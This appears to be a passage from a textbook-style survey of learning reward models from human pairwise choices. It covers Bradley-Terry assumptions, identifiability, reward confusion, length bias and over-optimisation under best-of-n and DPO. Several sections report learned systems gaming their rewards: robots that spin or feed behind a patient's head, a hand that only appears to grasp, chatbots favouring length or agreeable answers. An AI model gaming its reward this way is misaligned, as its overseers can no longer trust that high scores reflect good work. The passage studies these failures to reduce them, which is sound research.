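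With personal scores, the three-group canteen could serve each customer's favourite dinner. If it can cook only one dish, it still has to decide whose preferences count. Mixtures have the same limitation. Even when responses can differ between people, a chatbot needs some way to identify which type of user it has.

A *worst-group objective* resolves the conflict by optimising for whichever group does worst, but the result depends on how "worst" is measured. In the grant example, if we minimise the larger of the two income groups' training losses, the two responses tie, because any score gap that suits one group raises the other's loss. If we instead maximise the utility of the worst-off group, the grant response loses, because high-income students get 0 from it and everyone gets 1 from the alternative. A third option is to minimise the largest drop in utility that either group takes from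 its own favourite response. The grant response then wins, because low-income students lose 9 without it, while high-income students lose only 1 with it.

| Method | What it needs | Result in the grant example |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled scorer | Anonymous pairs | Leaves out the grant |
| Range of scores, compared by low score | Anonymous pairs that reveal the spread | Leaves out the grant |
| Mixture | A few types, and a way to tell a student's type | Depends on the student |
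| Personal scorer | Enough answers from each student | Depends on the student |
| Smallest worst-group training loss | Group labels | Tie |
| Highest worst-group utility | Group labels and comparable utilities | Leaves out the grant |
| Smallest worst-group sacrifice | Group labels and comparable utility differences | Includes the grant |

The last two rows require us to compare how much different people care, which pairwise choices don't record. Fitting a separate Bradley-Terry scorer to each group doesn't provide a common scale either, because the score gaps depend on how consistently the group's members choose. A group whose members all agree gets large gaps even if none of them cares much, and careless answers shrink the gaps even if the outcome matters a great deal to the group.

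## Can what a person wants be recovered from choices at all?

Choices alone can't fully reveal what a person wants, even if she answers every question any number of times and the network can fit every answer. Perfectly consistent answers reveal how she ranks her options but not how much she prefers one to another. Inconsistent answers can also reveal the strength of her preferences, but only if we know how the inconsistencies arise. No amount of behaviour shows which of her choices were mistakes. Some of these ambiguities are harmless, depending on what the network's scores are used for. Resolving the others requires assumptions about people that can't come from choice data.

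### What an order leaves out

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Suppose a diner always picks salmon over curry and curry over soup. Any scores that rank the dishes in that order reproduce her choices, so her utilities are identifiable only up to an increasing transformation. A meal planner that picks one dish from a menu does equally well with any of these scores.

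The gaps between values matter once there is risk. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to bring a win or a loss worth −10. The risky action is better than the safe one if the win is worth 11, for an average of 0.5, but worse if the win is worth 9, for an average of −0.5. In both cases, someone who compares the outcomes without error prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so the agent can't learn from her answers whether to take the risk.

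Errors can supply the missing information. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise reveal more than noiseless comparisons, because the error rate depends on the gap in value between the two options. But the informative errors may be very rare. If the values above are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a person mistakenly prefers the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 answers when the win is worth 11, and once in 8,100 when it is worth 9. Unlimited data would distinguish the two cases, but a realistic dataset might contain no such errors.

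We could also ask the diner about gambles. If she is indifferent between getting curry for sure and a one-in-three chance of salmon with soup otherwise, then curry's utility is a third of the way from soup's to salmon's. This method doesn't need her choices to be noisy, but it assumes that she judges gambles by their average utility, and the gambling experiments described earlier showed that people often don't.

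### Gaps that depend on the assumed noise

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the gap between their scores. Unlimited choices therefore determine the scores only up to a constant added to all of them. A chatbot's reward model has a separate constant for each prompt, because annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt. Adding five points to every answer to a cooking question, and none to answers about tax, changes none of the predicted choices. Raheja and Pochhi show that the constant also cancels in the standard training objective. The added points would matter, however, to a developer who compared scores across prompts to find the questions the chatbot answers worst. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another.

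All this depends on the noise having the right distribution. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) list the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each response has a fixed utility. An annotator adds a personal bias to each utility and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between her two biases follows a logistic distribution. If it follows a normal distribution instead, the probability of choosing A over B is Φ(u(A) − u(B)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and u is the utility. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this older model in 1927.

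Suppose a diner's choices follow Thurstone's model, but we fit Bradley-Terry scores to them. She compares curry with soup and salmon with soup as often as we like.

| Dinner | True utility | Chosen over soup | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0 | – | 0 |
| Curry | 1 | 84.1% | 1.67 |
| Salmon | 3 | 99.87% | 6.61 |

The Bradley-Terry model orders the dishes correctly and fits the choices perfectly, but it puts salmon four times as far above soup as curry, instead of three. A normal distribution has thinner tails than a logistic one, so fitting a nearly unanimous choice with this model requires a disproportionately large gap.

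Suppose the planner can book a restaurant that always has curry, or one that has salmon 30% of the time and only soup otherwise. The second restaurant's average true utility for her is 0.9, which is lower than the first's. But its average fitted score is 1.98, higher than the first's 1.67, so the planner wrongly books the second.

The gaps also matter when developers train a chatbot with a penalty for moving away from its starting model. In Raheja and Pochhi's solution, each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. If the three dinners start out equally likely and β is 1, the chatbot answers salmon 84% of the time with the true utilities but 99% with the fitted scores. Changing β can't correct this, because it multiplies every gap by the same factor.

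More comparisons could expose the error. The fitted scores predict that the diner picks salmon over curry 99.3% of the time, but she does so 97.7% of the time. With unlimited records of all three pairs, a developer would see that no Bradley-Terry scores fit them all. Choosing a better model would still require an assumption, such as that the noise is equally large for every pair.

### Rewards that comparisons can't separate

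More ambiguity arises when people compare clips of behaviour and a network has to assign a reward to each moment, as in Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments. Suppose one reward function gives a robot waiter 10 points for delivering a dish. Another gives it 4 for picking the dish up, takes away 4 if it puts the dish back, and gives it 6 for delivering the dish. Every complete run that starts and ends with empty hands has the same total under both, so comparing complete runs can't distinguish them. Comparing shorter clips can, because picking up the dish is worth 0 under the first function and 4 under the second. But the ambiguity is harmless, since the same behaviour is best under both.

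Knox and colleagues give an example in which adding a constant to the reward does harm. An agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so it does best by getting there quickly. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so a model that compares totals makes the same predictions as before. But the agent now gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers often make every run of a task equally long.

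Skalse and colleagues distinguish harmless from harmful ambiguity by grouping together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The data are good enough for a given purpose if every function in the group leads to the same result. Most kinds of data they studied pass this test for finding the best behaviour in a fixed environment. Comparisons without noise are an exception when outcomes are random, as in the gamble above. Using the learned reward in a new environment is riskier. If the effects of some actions change after a learner has inferred rewards from someone's behaviour, that behaviour may put essentially no limit on the rewards for those actions.

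These theorems assume that the learner knows how the person turns rewards into choices. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely match the assumed models and leave the effects of this mismatch to future work.

### Preferences or mistakes?

Suppose a diner orders curry every night. She may love curry and choose well, hate it and reliably pick the dish she likes least, or want nothing in particular and order it out of habit. All three explanations predict the same orders, however many nights we watch.

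Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalize this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's rationality and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. They assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

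The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function, and argue as follows:

- Any explanation lets us compute the person's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function. An explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
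- "She wants nothing and just does these things" needs only that description and a few extra lines. So does "she wants to do exactly what she does". Both are about as short as an explanation can be.
- Any sensible explanation has a mirror image in which she wants the opposite and plans to get the least of what she wants. This adds only two minus signs.
- A sensible explanation is probably longer than the trivial ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

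The last step is a qualitative argument, not a proof. The other steps depend on using a reasonable programming language, since we could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short. But by choosing such a language, we would be assuming the answer.

The result applies to a learner that assumes nothing beyond simplicity, but preference networks assume more. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people pick the better option more than half the time, which rules out the explanation that the diner hates the curry she keeps ordering. It also predicts a 50–50 split between options she values equally, which rules out the explanation that she is indifferent and orders from habit. The remaining explanation is that she wants what she tends to choose, so the model treats a mistake she makes every time as a preference.

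### Assumptions about error

Armstrong and Mindermann respond to their own theorem by proposing to add *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people routinely judge one another's choices to be irrational, and often agree in these judgments. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. The task is then to find a small set of these assumptions that is enough to infer the rest.

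Suppose a diner picks curry over salmon 62% of the time when curry is at the top of the menu, but only 18% of the time when salmon is. Her log-odds of choosing curry are about 0.5 and −1.5. If the top position adds a fixed amount to a dish's score, that amount is 1, and salmon's score is otherwise 0.5 higher than curry's. Under this assumption, her choices determine the size of the position effect, but not whether it is a mistake. If she is tired and reads only the first line, we should ignore the effect when inferring what she wants. If she knows that the restaurant lists its freshest dish first, she has a good reason to favour the top position.

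A model could include a list of known biases, but Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such a list may leave out important ones. Others have proposed learning the biases along with the preferences, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies unless the possible biases are limited. Tan and colleagues favour *resource-rational* models, which assume that people make good use of limited time and attention. This narrows the range of possible errors, but it is still an assumption about people.

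Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of feedback leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, provided neither contains all the information in the other. They add that most kinds of feedback seem to have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so watching a person in several environments may help more. We could also ask the diner why she ordered the curry, but we would have to assume that she usually knows her reasons and reports them honestly.

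Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can distinguish between motives that fit the same decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one hand he could hold would beat, and she calls his bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the hand that beats hers. The two motives are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. If we could see that she estimated her chances from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But to learn this by examining her brain, or a program, we would first have to know what its internal signals represent.

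### Do people judge clips by results or by decisions?

Knox and colleagues directly tested Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, which Knox and colleagues call the *partial return*. One clip might show a car speeding towards a wall without yet hitting it, and another a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

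The alternative is to judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. If actions have predictable effects,

regret = value of the starting position − (reward during the clip + value of the final position),

where a position's value is the total reward that the best behaviour would earn from there. The speeding car has high regret because its position has become much worse. The regret model puts the difference between the two clips' regrets into the usual logistic function, so the clip with less regret is the likelier choice.

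Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a point or two. Participants then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

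| Model of the chooser | Average loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model typically assigned a probability of 57% to the answer the person chose, compared with 54% for the partial return model. The difference is modest, but it wasn't the only evidence for the regret model. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

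Knox and colleagues also used each model to learn a reward function from these answers, then tested how well an agent would play with it. Both models always led to nearly optimal play with about 180 or more preferences, and the regret model did so more often with between 18 and 91. Part of the data had been collected specifically to improve the partial return model's performance. Without that part, the partial return model led to worse play than random moves.

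The study covers a single game in which actions had predictable effects and people had been told what each event was worth. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. The distinction between the two models matters less for chatbots, because an annotator typically compares two complete answers to the same prompt. The models make the same predictions when two clips start from the same position, have predictable effects and run to the end of the task.

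*Partial return* remains the most common assumption, largely because it is simpler to use, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). That paper explores the opposite remedy, influencing people to answer in ways that fit the model. This could make the data easier to interpret, but the developer then has to decide how people should judge.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the network is trained as if they judged by partial return. The network then learns how much worse each action is than the best available one, called the *optimal advantage*, and this is used as a reward. If the network learns it exactly, the best actions score 0 and all others score less, so an agent that maximises the total still behaves well. But if every score is slightly too high,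 the agent can again gain by never finishing. The scores also become outdated when the environment changes. If a road closes, a detour that used to be a mistake may become the best route, although the person's goals are the same.

### What a wrong model recovers

For many purposes, the order of the options is enough. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since it is used to pick out good ones. They call this goal *order consistency*, show that Bradley-Terry training achieves it under their assumptions, and propose a simpler alternative that uses ordinary binary classifiers. Their argument holds for choosing the best of several finished responses, but not for the restaurant gamble or for training with a penalty, where it also matters how much better one option is than another.

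Bradley-Terry training can recover the correct order of a person's preferences even if it assumes the wrong choice probabilities. Suppose one person's chance of choosing A over B always rises with the utility gap, but doesn't follow the logistic curve that the model assumes. An option with higher utility still wins more often against every rival, so it has a higher average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks options by this rate when all pairs are equally common, so the learned order is correct in that case.

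Uneven comparisons can even produce the wrong order. Suppose we add a steak with a true utility of 3.1 to the table of dinners above and compare it only with curry. The diner picks the steak 98.2% of the time, so its Bradley-Terry score is 5.68, which is 4.01 above curry's. Salmon has a higher score, 6.61, although the diner likes it slightly less than the steak. This happens because the single comparison between salmon and soup exaggerated the gap more than the two smaller steps from steak to curry and from curry to soup did.

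According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), training finds the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit the pairs people happened to compare. Apart from a constant, the loss it minimizes is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If the model is wrong, a different selection of pairs can therefore give different scores, even for one person with unlimited data.

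Their other main result gives the scores a meaning that doesn't involve utility. Suppose the winning and losing responses to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. Then the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, and a response's score is

score = log(probability among winners / probability among losers).

For example, suppose curry makes up 50% of winners and 20% of losers, salmon 30% of each, and soup 20% of winners and 50% of losers. Their scores are 0.92, 0 and −0.92, and curry beats soup in 86% of their comparisons.

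Pukdee and colleagues note that a developer can create such data deliberately, with one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. The scores then measure how much more typical a response is of the first generator than of the second. They reflect what people want only to the extent that the choice of generators does. Conversely, if Bradley-Terry scores reproduce a set of choice probabilities exactly, two independent sources could have produced the same probabilities. So even a perfect fit doesn't show that a person with fixed utilities made the choices.

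### Are choices the right evidence?

Tan and colleagues challenge our assumption that the diner already has preferences to be found. They argue that people construct preferences from more basic reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing, and that the result depends on the context. A diner who cares about animals, her health and her grandmother's recipes may have no settled ranking of dinners until she sees a menu. A score could then predict her choice without representing any of the reasons behind it, and she might choose differently after thinking about those reasons.

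She may also be misinformed. If she picks the salmon because she wrongly believes it is fresh, her choice helps predict what she will order but is poor evidence of what she wants. Even unlimited records of that choice wouldn't reveal the problem.

Preferences also change, and the system that learns them may cause the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that judging a system only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences can't distinguish one that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want. For example, a meal planner could serve saltier food each week until the diner found less salty food bland, and her choices would then match its scores better than before. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a similar worry about manipulative advertising, where a system might infer from people's purchases that they really like the product.

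Tan and colleagues therefore propose to align AI systems with standards for their social roles, such as what makes a good assistant, and to have the people affected negotiate those standards. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their different values against one another.

The best defence of choice data is that choices can be evidence of what people want without defining it. They are easy to collect, and they let us check a model's predictions. Tan and colleagues themselves call the assumption that people act to satisfy their preferences "wildly successful" as a foundation for economics and other fields. Collecting choices under better conditions can also make them stronger evidence. We can tell the diner how old the salmon is, let her think, and ask again a month later. If her answers stay the same, they are less likely to come from misinformation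 or a passing mood. The proposed alternative needs similar evidence, because someone has to find out which standards people accept and whether a given response meets them. Annotators could judge which of two responses better follows an agreed rule, and a preference network could learn from their judgements.

This defence works well when a person understands the options and the system has little influence over her later choices, as when she picks between two translations of a letter. It works less well for a planner that cooks for her every day for years. Her choices from before the planner arrived may be out of date, and her later choices partly reflect what it has served her, so someone has to decide which choices should count.

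## Why do trained preference networks misjudge options unlike those they were trained on?

Many scoring functions can fit the same comparisons but disagree about options that people never compared. The one that training produces may rely on a cue, such as length, that merely accompanied the better options. A test on similar comparisons can't expose this mistake. Searching for the highest-scoring option often exposes it, because the search moves towards unusual options, where the score is least reliable. More data, better inputs and fresh comparisons all reduce these errors, but none of the remedies below removes them completely.

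### One set of records, many scorers

Suppose our diner cares only about home cooking, but every record shows her choosing a spicy home-cooked dinner over a mild takeaway. A scorer can fit these records by giving home cooking 4 points and spice 0, or spice 4 points and home cooking 0, or 2 points to each. All three sets of weights give each of her choices a probability of 98%. But they disagree about a mild home-cooked dinner and a spicy takeaway, a pair that never appeared in the records. The first set favours the home-cooked dinner, the second favours the takeaway, and the third scores them equally.

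If both weights start at zero, training produces the tie. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the difference between the two dinners on that attribute, and here both differences are 1, so the weights stay equal. A cue with a larger difference gets a larger weight. Suppose the misleading cue is the length of the menu's description, which is 30 words longer for home-cooked dinners, and the network receives length in units of ten words. The weight on length then grows three times as fast as the weight on home cooking. It also multiplies a difference three times as large, so length contributes nine times as much to the gap between the two dinners' scores. Once that gap reaches 4 points, home cooking accounts for 0.4 of them and length for 3.6. If a takeaway then has the long description and a home-cooked dinner has the short one, the scorer gives the takeaway a 96% chance of winning.

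More records of the same kind would only make the scorer more confident, and it would get every held-out record right. To correct it, we need records of options that have only one of the two attributes, such as a well-described takeaway that she turns down.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem *reward confusion* and compares it to a known failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin that the player has to collect is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The CoinRun agent receives the correct reward throughout, whereas a preference network has less information because it must first infer the reward from comparisons.

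### Robots that scored well and failed

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They took a skilled robot policy, made it act at random some of the time to produce good and bad runs, and used each task's known true reward to mark the better run in each pair. This gave them 52,326 comparisons without any human error. They trained a scorer on these comparisons and tested it on 1,770 pairs from other runs. Then they trained a new robot policy to maximise the learned score.

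| Task | Test pairs ordered correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots failed because the learned reward favored the wrong behavior, not because they lacked training. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the failing policy 45.0 points and the competent one 3.4, while the true reward gave them −42.7 and −5.6. The failing arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training runs, speed was slightly correlated with success, but no run included spinning nearly that fast.

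The feeding robot's true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, whichever side the spoon is on. In nearly all the training runs the spoon approached from the front, so the signed difference between the two positions predicted success just as well. Both measures are 5 when the spoon is 5 cm in front of the mouth, and both are 0 at the mouth. But when the spoon is 5 cm behind the mouth, the distance is 5 and the signed difference is −5. That scored better than the 0 of a perfect delivery, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

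Tien and colleagues then varied the set-up to see what helped. Removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose misleading input was one the true reward depends on. Larger scorers didn't reliably do better. In the scratching task, more data, larger networks and cleaner inputs all failed, but performance rose sharply once the scorer received an explicit signal that the itch had been scratched.

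Missing inputs were just as harmful. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward worked well, the success rate dropped from 97.3% to 4.0% when information about the food was removed from the scorer's inputs. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward, also without observing the food, succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the difficulty was in learning the reward rather than doing the task.

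Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor predictor of these failures. Some scorers with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse robot behaviour than scorers that were trained on less data and reached 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for straying from the training runs, but this made performance worse. The penalty came from another learned network, which the robot also exploited.

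### Length, confidence and agreement

People often prefer the longer of two chatbot answers because it contains more, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention earlier experiments at OpenAI in which trained chatbots wrote very long answers even where people would have preferred a short one. Direct preference optimisation has the same weakness, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models rely more on length, as do models that training has kept close to their starting point.

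Correcting for length during training only partly solves the problem. In the same 2024 study, a correction changed how much quality the chatbot gained for a given amount of training, but it didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. SimPO, a variant of DPO, scores a response by its average log-probability per token, so a long answer gains nothing from its length alone. In a comparison by Umer and colleagues, SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 40.3% for DPO, though its answers were on average less than 1% shorter. SimPO also drops the comparison with the starting model and adds a target margin, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the length correction. More flexible scorers don't solve the problem by themselves either, since chatbots trained with the General Preference Model wrote longer answers than those trained with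 Bradley-Terry.

A learned preference for confident or agreeable answers is harder to correct than one for long answers, because the annotators' choices may already contain the error. An annotator who can't check the answers may pick the one that sounds surer or agrees with her. Gao and colleagues cite an example from Christiano and colleagues in which a simulated robot hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball, because people judged it by what they saw. A held-out test wouldn't reveal such an error, since the same annotators would make it there too. New comparisons between short good answers and long bad ones can separate length from quality. Similar comparisons for agreement help only if the annotators can tell which answer is good, for example because they have a reference answer or time to check.

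Another approach is to look for wrong labels in the data. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a version of DPO that keeps comparisons matching the model's predictions at full weight and corrects only those that contradict them. In simulations with purely random label errors, this reduced the relative error in the learned weights by about 40%, from 0.632 to 0.381. The reduction was only 21%, from 0.666 to 0.526, when label errors depended on an irrelevant feature, as they would if annotators favoured agreement. One would expect this difference, because the predictions of a model that has learned the bias no longer contradict the biased labels. The experiments also tuned every method on clean comparisons, which a developer with biased annotators may not have.

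### How the highest score finds the largest error

The simplest way to optimise a learned score is *best-of-n*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learned score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. On average, a high score is then half quality and half error. If we generate 1,000 responses, the one we keep has an average score of about 4.6 but an average quality of only about 2.3. The response with the highest quality would average about 3.2.

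So choosing the highest score favors large errors as well as high quality. But in this example the winner's true quality keeps rising with n, though more slowly than its score. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that, for errors of this kind, the expected quality is the score multiplied by quality's share of the total variance. For true quality to fall, the distribution of errors must have a different shape.

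Suppose instead that the scorer judges 99% of responses perfectly. The other 1% have a flaw it has never met, perhaps an invented quotation that looks like careful research. These responses have a true quality of −2, but the scorer gives them 5. On random pairs of responses the scorer is right 98% of the time, which would be an excellent result on any benchmark. Best-of-n then works out as follows:

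| Responses generated | Chance that at least one is flawed | Average learned score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.25 | 1.21 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.60 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 92% | 4.83 | −1.63 |

The flaw rarely appears among a few candidates, so selection usually works as intended. But a flawed candidate is selected whenever one is present, and a set of 256 almost certainly contains at least one. The learned score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

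### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Asking people to judge enough responses would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised a chatbot's responses against each scorer and checked the results with the gold model.

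They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the chatbot's original distribution of responses and the optimised one. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly: about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two formulas fit the change in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

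Both a and b depend on the scorer. The term with a describes the initial improvement, and the term with b describes the growing loss as responses become less like the training data. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the gain would peak at about 150 candidates and return to zero at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000.

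Reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself, needed far more KL divergence from the starting model to get the same improvement, and its losses also came later. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

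Larger scorers and more data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. All these experiments use the gold model's scores as the truth, so they leave out the errors people make when judging responses.

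The 2024 study of direct alignment methods found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Dropping the separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid over-optimisation.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their formula, the largest possible improvement grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed.

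The data limit how much a learner can improve because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. If a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside it, the learner can do no better than find the best of those 2M. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, which grows very slowly with m. Setting m = 2M, a thousand comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow at most 5.4. The formula needed testing because it assumes no generalisation to new responses, which is precisely what makes networks useful.

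A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and the scorers had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each scorer, the researchers generated up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached. With the smallest scorer, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too small a difference to tell which is right. With the two larger scorers and noiseless labels, the square root of the logarithm fitted significantly better.

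By this formula, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add only about 9% of the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000. The formula also suggests that the amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units. The same pattern held when a third of the labels disagreed with the true reward, though the fit was looser. Aouad and colleagues didn't use human choices or train a chatbot on the scores, and they name both as next steps.

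Larger networks therefore still have the same basic problem. They raised the peak in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but in the newer experiments the returns to data follow the same slow curve at all three network sizes.

### Fresh comparisons, ensembles and several scores

New comparisons address the problem more directly, because they come from the responses that the optimised chatbot now writes. Using their formula for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimate that if a developer divides the same total distance into k rounds and trains a new scorer before each, the final gain rises by b × d × log k. Four rounds would add about 1.4 × b × d. This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round. The added gain comes only from reducing the losses caused by unfamiliar responses, and ordinary random error in the scores would still lower a.

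An *ensemble* of several scorers avoids the expense of new human judgements. The developer can give each response the lowest of its scores. Suppose three scorers have different blind spots like the one in the table, each covering a random 1% of responses. Only one response in a million would fall in all three blind spots, so a set of 256 candidates would almost never contain one. But if the scorers learned from the same records, they may have picked up the same cue, and then the lowest score is as wrong as the others. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or deliberately pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), states that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

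Umer and colleagues keep several scores from a single network, as described in the section on cycles. Suppose three rescaled scores count equally, and a response gains 2 points on one that tracks length but loses 1.5 on each of the others. Its total falls by 1, so training discourages it, whereas a single score that responds mainly to length would have encouraged it. If one score begins to dominate anyway, their monitor reduces its weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is one of the few remedies here with a measured effect on a trained chatbot, though the win rates in that section come from the method's inventors.

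### Why preference training leaves wrong rankings in place

Chatbots trained on comparisons often give the preferred response in a pair a lower probability than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher probability. They tested well-known open models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning, and most scored below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset, four such models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, partly because preferred responses tend to be longer and every extra word makes a text less probable. Adjusting for length raised this to 53% or 54%, still close to guessing.

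DPO's objective explains much of this. It scores a response only by how much more probable it has become than under the starting model, or *reference model*, so it doesn't matter to the loss which response is more probable outright. Suppose the reference model finds the rejected response e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as the preferred one. Ratios like this are easy to reach with long texts, because the probabilities of all the words multiply. Let β, the strength of the tie to the reference model, be 0.1. Before training, the loss on this pair is 0.69, as it is for every pair. Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking becomes correct only when the loss falls to

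−log σ(β × 10) = −log σ(1) = 0.31.

If the reference model's log-ratio is 50 instead of 10, the loss has to fall to 0.0067. By then the pair affects the weights only about 1/75 as much as it did at the start, because training adjusts the weights most for pairs with a high loss. The model can therefore greatly reduce its average loss by widening gaps that were already correct, while most wrong rankings stay wrong.

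Chen and colleagues trained three models of different sizes on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot responses. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest. These pairs came from the training data, so the failure was not caused by new options.

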